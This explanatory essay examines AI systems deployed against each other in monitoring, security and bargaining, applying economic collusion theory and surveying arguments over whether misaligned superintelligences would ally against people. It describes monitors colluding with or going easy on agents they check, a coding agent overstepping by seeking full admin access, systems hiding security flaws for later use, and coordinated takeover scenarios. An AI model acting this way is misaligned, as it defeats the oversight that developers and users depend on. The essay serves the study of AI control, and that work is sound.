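# AI systems deployed against one another in monitoring, security and competition

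## The three settings and what it means to be on opposing sides

People and companies increasingly set AI systems to work against one another. Software developers have one system check another's actions for mistakes or sabotage. Attackers and defenders of computer networks both use AI to search for weaknesses, sometimes in the same programs. Buyers and sellers have begun letting AI systems bargain for them. Most of these systems are agents, meaning they take actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or making offers. An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

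All of this assumes that the two sides actually oppose each other. A check protects nobody if the checker goes along with what it checks, and customers gain little from rival sellers whose agents have stopped competing. How safe this assumption is depends a good deal on who owns the two sides and what each side gains by winning, which differ between monitoring, security and trade.

### A case from each setting

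In Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, a Claude model writes and runs software for its user. Someone at Anthropic asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a cloud role that would have granted full administrative control of the account. A second AI system, which checks the agent's actions before they run, detected the mismatch and blocked the action. An AI system that reads what another AI system does and flags or scores it is called a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the incident and announces that new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans would run under the monitor from August.

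Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people do this job badly. Users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is wide, though people may do better on real projects, since the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake.

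In the billing incident, Anthropic had built both the agent and the monitor and was the principal for both. When there is an outside customer, that customer is the principal for both systems, and Anthropic still supplies them. The agent succeeds by finishing the task, and the monitor succeeds by letting few dangerous actions through and blocking few harmless ones. The two are less opposed than they sound, because stopping an agent that is behaving properly does not count as success for the monitor.

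In security, the two sides have different owners. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let attackers take full control of a server. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70% of websites needed the update. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a key part in finding the problem. Attackers also used AI. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that within about a day of the first public warning, the security firm watchTowr was seeing attacks that used tools written with AI. The firm said nobody had yet succeeded, while Krebs cited experts who said attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

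As far as those reports show, attackers used AI only after the flaws were public, so the race was to exploit or fix a known flaw. Two cases at Google concern the earlier race to find flaws, though neither shows both sides using AI to search for the same one. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes how Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, but does not say whether the attackers had used AI. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that criminals used a model to find and exploit an unknown flaw. The group thinks its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented a mass attack, but does not credit that discovery to AI.

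In security, software makers and security firms use AI to help get software flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. Criminals and states use AI to exploit flaws that are still open, so one side's gain is very nearly the other's loss. Both sides can use the same model. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed state-sponsored hackers using Gemini, Google's own model, to look for vulnerabilities, while Google uses Gemini to repair them.

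The haggling case is gentler. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees an AI agent each in December 2025 and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week, with no human stepping in once bargaining had begun. One agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for around $75. The buyer's agent, which wrote in the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request, bid $55, and they settled on $65. Both agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

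The principals here were two colleagues, and every dollar one saved on the bike was a dollar less for the other. Each agent got its aims from an interview with its owner about what to buy or sell, at what price and in what manner. The experiment was unusual because Anthropic supplied both agents and ran the market. In ordinary commerce, the buyer and seller would each bring their own agent, quite possibly from different developers. In trade, unlike in an attack on a server, both sides usually want a deal, so the seller wants a high price but not one so high that the buyer walks away.

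### Opposed roles and opposed interests

In each of these cases, someone assigned the systems opposing roles. A system's role is the task it has, while its interest is the outcomes that its training or goals lead it to favour. Having an interest in this sense doesn't imply having feelings. People's roles and interests often differ. For example, an auditor who depends on a client's fees has the role of finding faults but an interest in not finding too many.

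AI systems can also have opposing roles without favouring opposing outcomes, because a role is often just a set of written instructions given to a general-purpose model after training. Anthropic made both its monitor and its bargaining agents from Claude models in this way. The instructions set the two sides against each other, but they leave in place whatever the models learned to favour during training, and two copies of one model learned the same things.

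*Project Deal* offers a little evidence on how much instructions affect the way agents bargain. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found that this made no statistically significant difference to how likely their goods were to sell, to what they paid as buyers or, after accounting for their higher initial asking prices, to what they received as sellers. This doesn't establish that the Claudes were going easy on each other, since hard bargaining may simply not work well between agents, and 69 volunteers are a small sample. Another exchange in the same market hints more strongly at favoritism, though it is even less conclusive. One employee had told her agent to buy itself a present, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent replied that it was delighted they would be going to "a fellow Claude". Nobody lost more than a dollar or two, and language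 models readily produce pleasantries, but the buyer's identity was irrelevant to the seller's agent's task.

Owners who want each system's interests to match its role can try to reward the two sides for different things. Under Holden Karnofsky's "checks and balances" proposal, in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, training would reward one system for answers that people rate highly, and its auditor for showing that a highly rated answer misleads. The two sides can therefore be the same in model or in reward. Two copies of one model may work for opposed rewards, as the bike's buyer and seller did in effect. Two models from rival developers may share a reward, for instance if a company scores both its coding agent and its monitor on how quickly a product ships. A shared reward gives the two systems a reason to cooperate, while a shared model makes them more likely to go wrong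 together and perhaps makes it easier for each to anticipate the other.

### Which model should do the watching

In monitoring, the developer usually chooses both the monitor and the model being monitored, based on what it believes about their interests. Researchers call a model trusted if its developer is confident that it is not working against the developer, and untrusted otherwise. A model can be untrusted without having done anything wrong, because it might be misaligned and capable enough to hide this during testing. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

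The trusted model tends to be the weaker one because a system that cannot plan a long deception is easier to vouch for than one that can. Cold Takes argues for using limited systems as checks because their lower capability makes them less dangerous, and because a powerful model would have to deceive a whole variety of them as well as the humans. But a weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger agent has done, and it will pass harmful work that is too subtle for it to distinguish from good work.

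A monitor as capable as the agent avoids that problem. It can follow the same code and understand the same consequences, and the agent may find it harder to learn to fool something like a copy of itself. But a developer that can't vouch for the agent can't vouch for the copy either, so it can trust this monitor less than a weaker one. If training gave the agent an unintended goal, it probably gave the monitor the same one, and the monitor might then serve that goal best by not reporting what it finds. The two might not even need to communicate, since each could predict what the other would do by working out what it would do itself. Agents that were meant to work separately have already cooperated in one real incident, which took place in 2026 and involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

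Claude Code's monitor does not fit neatly into either arrangement. When Anthropic described it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it came from the same family as the agents it checked. Anthropic listed four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps in trying to help, it makes an honest mistake, an outsider hijacks it with planted instructions, or it is misaligned. The company tuned the monitor to catch the first two, and wrote that it was not then seeing misaligned agents in practice. The monitor's record is therefore good evidence of how well one model catches another's overstepping and honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the agent were working against its developer and the monitor were inclined to do the same.

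### A monitor passes bad code: four explanations

Suppose a coding agent submits a change with a security hole, and the monitor lets it through. An outside observer sees only the wrong verdict, which could have at least four causes.

Collusion is the most alarming of these. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual definition in economics, in which several actors coordinate to depart from the rules and gain an advantage that harms others. When AI systems are meant to check or compete with each other, collusion harms the people who rely on the check or the competition. In the example, the monitor harms the developer by recognising the hole and passing it anyway, because doing so helps the agent towards something they both favour.

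Collusion can also be tacit, where each side adjusts to what the other does, without communicating or agreeing to anything, until they settle into a pattern that benefits both. Economists know this best from markets, where firms that only watch and match one another can end up charging a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the competitive level. A monitor and an agent could drift the same way if training rewarded both for uninterrupted work. The monitor would learn that flagging a certain kind of shortcut lowers its reward, and the agent would learn that such shortcuts get through, so both would earn more reward while the code got worse.

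An agent and its monitor can make the same error without cooperating. The agent wrote a security hole because it did not recognise the flaw, and the monitor misses it for the same reason, having been built or trained in a similar way. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook will likewise give the same wrong answer without copying.

Leniency lies in between. The monitor can recognise the fault but judges it too gently, perhaps because the code resembles its own or comes from another AI system. The monitor does not do this in exchange for anything, and the agent need not do anything to cause it. One form of leniency is self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action more favourably when someone presents the action as the model's own. Leniency is weaker than peer-preservation, in which a model acts against its assigned task to protect another model from shutdown. (In competition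 law, "leniency" instead means a reduced penalty for the first member of a cartel to confess.)

Investigators could first test whether the monitor can recognise the hole at all by giving it the same code as a separate exercise, with no agent involved. If it still finds nothing, and another developer's monitor finds the hole immediately, correlated error becomes the most likely explanation. But a misaligned monitor could fail the exercise on purpose, so the test is most reassuring when the developer already trusted the monitor.

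If the monitor does recognise the hole, the next test is to change the name the code is submitted under. A monitor that flags the code under a human programmer's name but passes identical code under the agent's does not have a blind spot. This suggests leniency, but a colluding monitor would show the same favouritism, so distinguishing the two requires checking which faults get through. Leniency should extend to trivial slips and serious holes alike, and to agents the monitor has never dealt with, whereas collusion should mostly involve faults that advance a common goal. Collusion may also leave traces in messages between the two systems or in the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A clean chain of thought proves little, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its verdict.

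Tacit collusion develops over time, so a developer can look for it in the agents' history. The pattern should be absent at the start and grow over repeated dealings or rounds of training, and it should weaken when the developer brings in a new partner or changes what the monitor gains by staying quiet. Copies of the same model are harder to test this way, because they might coordinate the first time they meet, leaving no messages or history to find. Idowu and colleagues write that, with large language models, it is nearly impossible to prove whether an agent meant to coordinate or stumbled into a collusive pattern that happened to benefit it. That seems right about intent, but the experiments above test only what changes the verdict, and a developer can act on the results. For example, a differently built monitor helps against a shared blind spot but not against a reward that favours silence.

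Anthropic tested its Claude Code monitor on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the monitor let about nine of them (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent to a step the user had never approved.

The detail about consent makes it much more likely that a monitor that identified a danger and passed it anyway was mistaken than that it was colluding with the agent. The mistake may well be a correlated one, with the agent and a monitor from the same family both reading the user's words too generously in the same way. Leniency is also possible, and running a monitor from another developer on the same 52 actions would help to decide between these explanations. A later trial also points towards error. The safety company Apollo Research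 inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about the systems it was protecting. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never been shown, the monitor then caught about half of those it had missed before, which suggests that it had missed them for lack of information. However, Apollo's researchers had written the attacks themselves, so there was no agent for the monitor to collude with.

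## What economic theory says about when rivals and auditors collude

Economists have studied collusion for decades, and two of their models match the settings in which people now put AI systems on opposing sides. One describes when rival sellers who face each other repeatedly stop competing. In the other, an employer hires one person to check on another, and the checker may stop reporting what they find. In both models, people collude when each of them gains more from colluding than from breaking the agreement, regardless of their character. Anyone who depends on the competition or the check can therefore try to prevent collusion by changing those incentives.

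### Two shops and a high price

Suppose two shops sell the same product and each sets its price once a month. If both charge a high price, each makes a profit of 10 that month, and if both charge a low price, each makes 4. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and makes 18, while the other makes 1. In any single month, a shop therefore makes more by charging the low price, whether the other's price is high (18 instead of 10) or low (4 instead of 1). If the shops set prices only once, both would choose the low price and make 4 each.

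When two shops compete every month, each can respond to what the other did before. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) analyses a simple strategy in which each shop charges a high price until one undercuts the other, and both compete from then on. This is tacit collusion, because the shops never have to speak to each other.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a shop cares about later months. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) defines it as the weight a firm places on future profits, so one euro in the next period counts as δ euros now, and one euro two periods away counts as δ² euros. A patient firm has a δ close to 1, while a firm that cares almost only about today has a δ close to 0.

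Call the monthly profit D for a shop that undercuts, C for one that colludes and N for one in normal competition. A shop that keeps its price high earns C every month. In today's money that is C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A shop that undercuts earns D this month and N in every later month, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

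Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With D = 18, C = 10 and N = 4, this comes to 8/14, or about 0.57. Undercutting earns a shop an extra 8 once and then costs it 6 in every later month, so a shop with δ above 0.57 does better not to undercut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for two sellers who may differ in patience. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion.

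Hardly any business is impatient enough to fall below the 0.57 threshold. A shop would have to prefer one euro today to 1.70 euros next month before undercutting became worthwhile. But δ also falls when the market might not last. If both shops see a 30% chance each month that the whole market will disappear, their δ is about 0.7 even if they are otherwise perfectly patient.

Two shops with δ = 0.7 can still keep the price high. If N rises from 4 to 8 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 8/10, or 0.8, and the collusion breaks down. The high price is as profitable as before, and so is undercutting it, but the shops now earn more under competition, so the threat of returning to it deters them less.

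Collusion also breaks down when sellers can undercut each other unseen. Keppo and colleagues add a probability, ρ, that a seller's rival detects the undercutting, and the threshold becomes (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). With the original profits and a 50% chance of detection, the threshold is 8/11, or 0.73, which is again too high for shops with δ = 0.7 to sustain collusion. Secret discounts are therefore dangerous to a cartel, and published prices can help it by making undercutting easier to detect.

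Collusion is also harder to sustain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can win more customers by undercutting. Ivaldi and colleagues analyze a more extreme market, in which whoever undercuts takes every customer and competition drives profits to zero. There, n sellers can sustain collusion only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two sellers and 0.67 for three. At a δ of 0.60, two sellers could hold the monopoly price indefinitely, while three would have to sell at cost.

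If both shops know which month is the last, they cannot sustain collusion at all. In the last month there is no later collusion to protect, so both undercut. Both can foresee this, so they also undercut in the month before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first month. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give this as the classic result for the prisoner's dilemma, the game the two shops are playing. They add that people seem to cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation is that players are uncertain about each other. If there is even a small chance that a player would retaliate when doing so hurts it too, that player has a reputation worth protecting.

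Shops that meet the condition can collude, but they may well not. Competing every month is also stable, since neither shop gains by raising its price alone. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that players who are patient enough can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on which one a particular industry will reach. The condition is therefore more useful for ruling out collusion than for predicting it.

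### An auditor who finds something

Auditing involves three parties, which Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, calls the principal, the supervisor and the agent. The agent is whoever does the work. In one example, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports to the owner, who can't judge the parts in time to pay the worker by their quality.

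If the engineer and the worker could not make private deals, the owner could pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's report. But a worker who loses money over every reported fault will offer the engineer something to leave faults out, and a flat wage gives the engineer no financial reason to refuse. In Tirole's example, if the owner can see only that the parts arrived, the engineer becomes useless, and the owner would do better not to hire one.

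In Tirole's 1986 version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The principal can then prevent collusion by making honest reporting worth more to the supervisor than the bribe.

Suppose a manager has overstated a subsidiary's profits and will lose a $60,000 bonus if the auditor reports it. The manager would pay up to $60,000 for the auditor's silence. The auditor receives a $30,000 fee either way, so the fee doesn't affect the decision to report. To get the report, the owner has to promise the auditor slightly more than $60,000 for evidence of overstated profits. The owner pays this reward only when the auditor finds something, and the forfeited bonus covers nearly all of it.

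Real auditors can exaggerate, however, and a large reward for bad news gives them a reason to. Supervisors can also abuse their power, and Tirole mentions that one who can fire workers could use the threat to blackmail them. The owner might instead shrink the manager's bonus. If the manager has only $20,000 at stake, the auditor's reward need only be just over $20,000, but the manager also has less reason to do the job well. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations tie rewards less closely to performance than theory would otherwise recommend, and rely so much on rigid rules that leave supervisors little to decide. If he is right, observed collusion understates the problem, because organisations have already given up a good deal to avoid it.

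Bribes in organisations are seldom money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole's examples are mostly favours. Workers spare a helpful foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors hire officials who once dealt with them. No court will enforce such a deal, so it often depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other again, just as the shops' high price does. Workers can also tell whether a supervisor covered for them, because they know how good their work really was, while the owner may need years to find out whether a supervisor is loyal.

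A supervisor can also take a payment not to investigate, and so never have any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the principal can ignore it when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information.

### Leniency, rotation and separate duties

Competition authorities offer leniency, often full immunity from fines, to the first cartel member to confess, which directly affects the condition under which the shops collude. Idowu and colleagues recount that MAN revealed the European truck cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. The other manufacturers paid €2.93 billion in total, and some had their fines reduced according to how early and how fully they had cooperated.

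The two-shop example shows what immunity adds to an ordinary fine. Suppose the risk of fines costs each shop an average of 2 a month for as long as the cartel lasts, including the month in which one of them undercuts. C falls to 8 and D falls to 16, so the threshold rises from 0.57 to 8/12, or 0.67. Shops with δ = 0.7 keep colluding. If a shop that undercuts can confess at the same time and escape the fine, its D returns to 18, the threshold rises to 10/14, or 0.71, and these shops stop colluding. The fines are no larger than before, but they now fall only on shops that stay in the cartel. Each shop also has to worry that the other will confess first, which makes staying in even less attractive. Immunity can work on bribery in a similar way, since a manager who pays an auditor for silence can rely on it less if the auditor can later confess and go free.

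Rotating auditors discourages collusion by making future favours less valuable. If there is only an even chance that the same auditor will return next year, next year's favours are worth half as much to both sides, and a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.45. If everyone knows that this year's audit is the auditor's last, the prospect of future favours can no longer sustain collusion. Tirole sees the same logic in the mobile corps of French civil servants, in firms' use of outside consultants and in anonymous peer review, where the referee and the author have no relationship to protect. Rotation also sacrifices information, because someone who has watched the same people for years knows more about them. It can help even without bribery. Idowu and colleagues note that regulators who deal with an industry for long enough may unwittingly adopt its way of thinking, and that agencies rotate their staff partly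 to prevent this.

Separating duties between auditors makes it more expensive to bribe them into silence. Suppose two auditors examine the subsidiary independently, and the owner promises $31,000 to whichever of them reports the overstated profits first. Each could collect that sum if the other stayed quiet, so the manager has to offer each of them at least $31,000. The total, $62,000, is more than the bonus, so the owner deters the bribe with about half the reward that a single auditor would require. The saving disappears if the auditors are partners who share their income, because together they can earn only $31,000 by reporting, and a bribe of $32,000 is enough to silence both.

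Separation can also mean keeping the people under inspection from controlling the inspectors or their pay. Adding another layer of inspectors is only a partial solution. Tirole remarks that every country with a special police force to check the police has found that it still has to work out who checks the special force.

Authorities can also redesign a market to make collusion harder to start. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice, which amounts to lowering ρ. Regulators can also limit what rivals learn about each other. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping, where companies announced price rises well ahead of time until the European Commission got them to stop. New competitors also make collusion harder. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile,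 entered the market in 2012, after which all three launched low-cost brands.

### Proposals for AI systems

Idowu and colleagues propose an AI counterpart for each of these human measures. Their version of leniency would give immunity to the first agent that breaks from a collusive pattern and hands over the relevant logs, with smaller benefits for agents that report later. An operator could also run agents solely to look for collusion among the others, with a bounty for findings that an overseer confirms. The operator would regularly rotate the model versions, the partners that agents deal with and the systems that monitor them. Separation of duties would apply largely to the humans. The team that trains agents to perform well should have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion or the penalties, and outside auditors should review the whole arrangement.

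One proposal they describe, which Banerjee put forward in 2023, can be applied to the shops' condition. A platform guarantees the revenue of the first pricing agent to cut its price, but pays out only if the other agents retaliate by cutting theirs. In the example, the guarantee raises the N of the shop that undercuts. If N reaches 10, the same as the profit from colluding, the threshold becomes 8/8, or 1, and shops that are less than perfectly patient cannot sustain the high price. In theory the platform never has to pay, because agents that expect the guarantee to work have no reason to collude.

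The mapping is conceptual, and its authors say they have not tested the full range of measures. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built and tested one scheme for groups of AI-controlled robots and other machines. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first to submit a valid report of collusion receives the other colluders' deposits, and an agent whose report proves false loses money. Liu and colleagues report that the scheme suppressed collusion in simulations and physical trials, with performance close to that of a group that never colluded.

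The proof that reporting always pays requires each deposit to be at least half the total profit from doing every task in the system honestly. If ten agents share the work equally, that is five times what each could expect to earn. The proof also assumes that the manager is honest and that the agents are rational and want the money.

Idowu and colleagues name several obstacles to applying anti-collusion measures that work on people to AI agents. One is that an agent's identity is easy to change. A convicted company remains the same company, but a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent with almost no effort. If a platform bars a model for colluding, the developer can bring back a version with 1% of its parameters changed, and nobody has settled how much has to change before it counts as a different agent. Leniency is also less effective, because immunity is worth little to an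 agent that can escape its record anyway.

Attribution is another obstacle. Investigators can trace a human cartel to particular meetings and who attended them, but it is extremely hard to determine which part of an AI system's network or which episode of training produced collusion. It is also unclear who should be held responsible, since one company may have built the model, another may have adapted it and a third may run the platform. Penalties could easily fall on a business that did not intend the collusion and had no practical way of knowing about it.

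Offering AI agents immunity for confessing to collusion has its own problems. A human informant knows that a cartel exists and can produce emails to prove it, but an agent may have learned a collusive pattern in training without any internal equivalent of knowing about it. In that case, it has nothing to confess. Any report it does make may be too vague to check. If the reward is too generous, agents could also learn to accuse innocent rivals, or to collude for a while and then take turns claiming immunity.

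### Payoffs, punishments and separate parties

Both economic models assume that each party has stable payoffs. The shops want profit this month and next, and the auditor prefers more money to less. It is much less clear what an AI agent wants, or whether it wants the same thing from one task to the next. Keppo and colleagues set an agent's patience through an instruction in its prompt, and they write that nobody knows how a language model processes that instruction. They use the theory as a benchmark without claiming that the agents reason their way to it, although patient agents did charge more than impatient ones in their experiments. They defend this approach by arguing that high prices harm customers whatever goes on inside the seller. That seems reasonable for a regulator who only wants to know whether prices are too high, but it is less useful to someone designing a reward for an AI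 auditor, who has to know what the auditor would accept in place of a bribe.

The models also assume that someone can pay or punish the parties. A developer can punish software that learns by trial and error fairly literally, by subtracting points during training. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty for charging more than the market average grew. For a language model that has finished training, the sanctions they propose are mostly restrictions, such as taking away tools or barring the agent from valuable transactions. These limit what the agent can do, but they deter it beforehand only if it cares about losing access. Liu and colleagues assume that agents care about losing their deposits.

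Finally, the two shops have to be separate parties with separate profits. If one owner collects the profits of both, undercutting only moves customers from one shop to the other and lowers the combined profit from 20 to 19. Such shops would keep the price high without patience or the threat of retaliation, even in a known final month. The auditors who share their income are in much the same position. A shared reward removes the conflict that both models assume.

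Similarity between rivals does much less to cause collusion. In the basic case that Ivaldi and colleagues analyse, the two firms sell the same product at the same cost and are still rivals. Similarity can nevertheless make collusion easier, because theory allows many stable outcomes and similar firms may more readily settle on the same one. Idowu and colleagues apply this argument to AI, expecting agents built on the same underlying model to be more likely to converge on a collusive pattern without communicating. They recommend using models from different developers.

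Copies of one model are harder to fit into this theory because it is unclear whether they count as two similar parties or as one. Liu and colleagues assume that each agent is a physically and logically independent party. Their proof depends on this assumption because a reporter profits only by taking the deposits of others. Idowu and colleagues treat the identity of copied and modified agents as an open question. Some writers on AI expect superintelligent systems always to find a way to cooperate, whatever rewards people set up between them.

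## Arguments over whether separate AI systems would side with one another against people

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Nobody can yet test whether several superintelligences would cooperate against people despite rewards meant to discourage it, so the dispute rests mostly on game theory and analogy.

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which helps the children. The children also keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the children to stay in power only until the sociopaths can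 take the chest.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, takes nearly the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that collusion among superintelligent systems would be fragile and that developers could readily avoid it. If he is right, people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any of them, and use those answers to make AI safer.

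### The alliance argument

Suppose a company runs twenty very capable AI systems whose goals are not the ones it intended. It has them check one another's work and rewards each for reporting the others. If they all report each other, the company stays in control. But if they all kept quiet and took control together, each might achieve more of its goals. Pessimists argue that it is naive to expect twenty systems much cleverer than the company to settle for an outcome that is worse for them just because the company arranged the rewards that way.

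This argument depends on four claims:

- The systems have goals that people would stop them from pursuing.
- Each system can expect more from acting with the others than from siding with people.
- The systems can recognise one another as possible allies and rely on one another to go through with the plan.
- People can neither detect the alliance nor offer its members better terms.

All four conditions have to be true of the same systems at the same time. Drexler objects to each, but his case against collusion mainly concerns whether the systems can rely on one another and stay undetected.

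### Goals worth allying over

Drexler doubts that very capable AI needs goals that would bring it into conflict with people. His example is machine translation. A good translation system may draw on knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but it only turns one text into another, and it has no goal that an alliance with, say, an accounting program would serve.

He would organise more ambitious work as companies and governments already do. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement of his case, describes some systems competing to propose plans and others competing to criticise them, while people choose between the plans. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and other systems monitor the budget and schedule. The whole organisation could achieve things that no human team could, though no part of it would need a goal beyond its own task.

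The main reply is that developers may not build AI this way. In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares two ways to train a programming system. A developer can reward it for writing the code a particular person would have written, or for writing whatever code achieves a given result. Karnofsky thinks the second approach is more likely to produce ambitious and unintended aims, but also guesses that it will get more done, so competition will favour it. Companies already sell agents that pursue a result over many steps. This supports his view of market demand, but doesn't show that those agents have dangerous goals.

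Drexler's argument about collusion does not depend on this point. He assumes there that the systems might deceive people in pursuit of undesirable goals, and asks whether they could do so together.

Another weakness in the claim about goals is that it has to be true of every system in a position to report the alliance, if one honest report is enough to expose it. With twenty systems, one or two might turn out more or less as their developers intended, and they could report the rest or form a rival coalition that includes people. The pessimists can answer that similar training tends to go wrong in similar ways, so a developer can't count on an exception. That answer is fairly strong for twenty copies of one model, but weaker for twenty systems that different companies trained for different purposes.

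### Rivals with a common obstacle

AI systems whose goals conflict with people's probably also have goals that conflict with each other's. For example, one might be trying to fill the world with data centres and another with solar panels. They might therefore fight, depending on how opposed their goals are.

Suppose two AI systems each score 1 for ending up in control of the world and 0 otherwise. If people stay in charge and switch both off, each scores 0. If the two systems instead removed people from power and tossed a coin for control, each would have a half chance of scoring 1, or 0.5 on average. Both would therefore have an incentive to make that deal, even though they would use the world very differently.

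Now suppose A considers a world under B's control as bad as a world under its own control is good, so it scores −1 if B wins. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to A, the same as being switched off, so A gains nothing from the alliance. The gain disappears only when the systems' goals are directly opposed, or close to it, so two systems whose goals merely differ could still both benefit from a deal. Developers can't currently instil exactly opposite goals in two systems, and a developer that could control goals so precisely would probably do better to build a single system it trusted.

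One objection to this reasoning is that the systems may not have equal chances of ending up in control. Once people are out of the way, the stronger system can take everything. If A expects to be the weaker one, its chance might be 5% rather than 50%, and a fairly modest offer from people would be worth more to it. Mutually misaligned systems therefore share an interest in removing people from control but have conflicting interests over how to divide the gains.

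This comparison can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the probability that the alliance succeeds, s the share of the world's resources that a system expects to keep if it does, and r the share it can expect if it sides with people. If the system values resources in proportion to their amount, it gains from joining when

p × s > r.

With twenty systems and an equal split, s is 5%. If the alliance has an even chance of success, joining is worth 2.5%, so a reliable promise of 3% to the first informant would be worth more. Some systems would accept much less. Karnofsky imagines AI with unintended aims that are fairly easy to satisfy, and such a system should prefer a small, certain reward to a gamble on a vast one.

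Giving the systems different owners has less effect than one might expect. If a firm's agent really favours the firm's interests, it has a reason to expose a plot that would ruin the firm. But if it is only assigned to serve the firm and has different goals of its own, r depends on what the firm can give it, just as it would under a single owner. The larger effect of separate ownership is indirect. It may lower p, because rival firms are more likely to have trained their systems differently, and each has its own staff watching for trouble and can shut a system down itself.

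Different rewards can do more, at least if training makes the systems favour what it rewards. Karnofsky gives an example from software security. A system with some unintended aim might notice a flaw in a program and keep quiet about it in case the flaw became useful later. Another system, trained only to find and fix flaws, has little reason to wait, because revealing the flaw earns it the most reward. Keeping quiet is riskier still if there are several such systems and each has to find flaws the others overlooked to do even moderately well, because one of the others will probably report the flaw anyway. Karnofsky suggests making these systems different enough that none can confidently predict what another will do.

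Both sides of the condition change as AI systems come to control more money, computers and machinery. An alliance becomes more likely to succeed, so p rises. People's promises also become less credible, because people have less left to pay with and less power to keep what they have. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares have the sociopaths take the chest instead of earning rewards from it. A payment scheme that works today could therefore stop working even if no one changes it.

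Yudkowsky and Soares think the stakes are highest when people ask AI systems to help solve alignment, the problem of building a superintelligence with the goals people intend. If the work succeeds, misaligned systems may never get another chance at the world's resources. In their analogy, the sociopaths are helping with a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that the systems will look hardest for ways to collude when the alignment work is nearly complete. If this is right, a good record on everyday tasks is weak evidence of how the same systems would behave when working on alignment.

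### Whether the systems could rely on one another

An agreement between AI systems to share control of the world is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Writers who expect such an alliance have suggested several ways around this problem.

According to one argument, AI systems could cooperate against people without communicating. For any goal and situation, some decisions are better than others, so systems that become better at reasoning should come to reason more alike. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A system considering betrayal would realise that the others would betray it too, leaving them all worse off, whereas if it cooperated, it could expect them to do the same. Similarly, two suspects who know each other well can give matching alibis when police question them separately, because each can guess what the other will say. The cooperation would exclude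 people, because they don't reason as the systems do and can't predict them.

But AI systems that reason alike can still decide differently if they have different goals and information, just as two perfect chess players will choose different moves if they are playing from different positions. Drexler also answers an extreme version of the argument, in which nearly isolated superintelligences work out that others like them exist and choose to collude. He replies that systems this perceptive would also work out that others unlike them exist, including competitors and hostile judges, and would correctly conclude that deception was risky or impossible.

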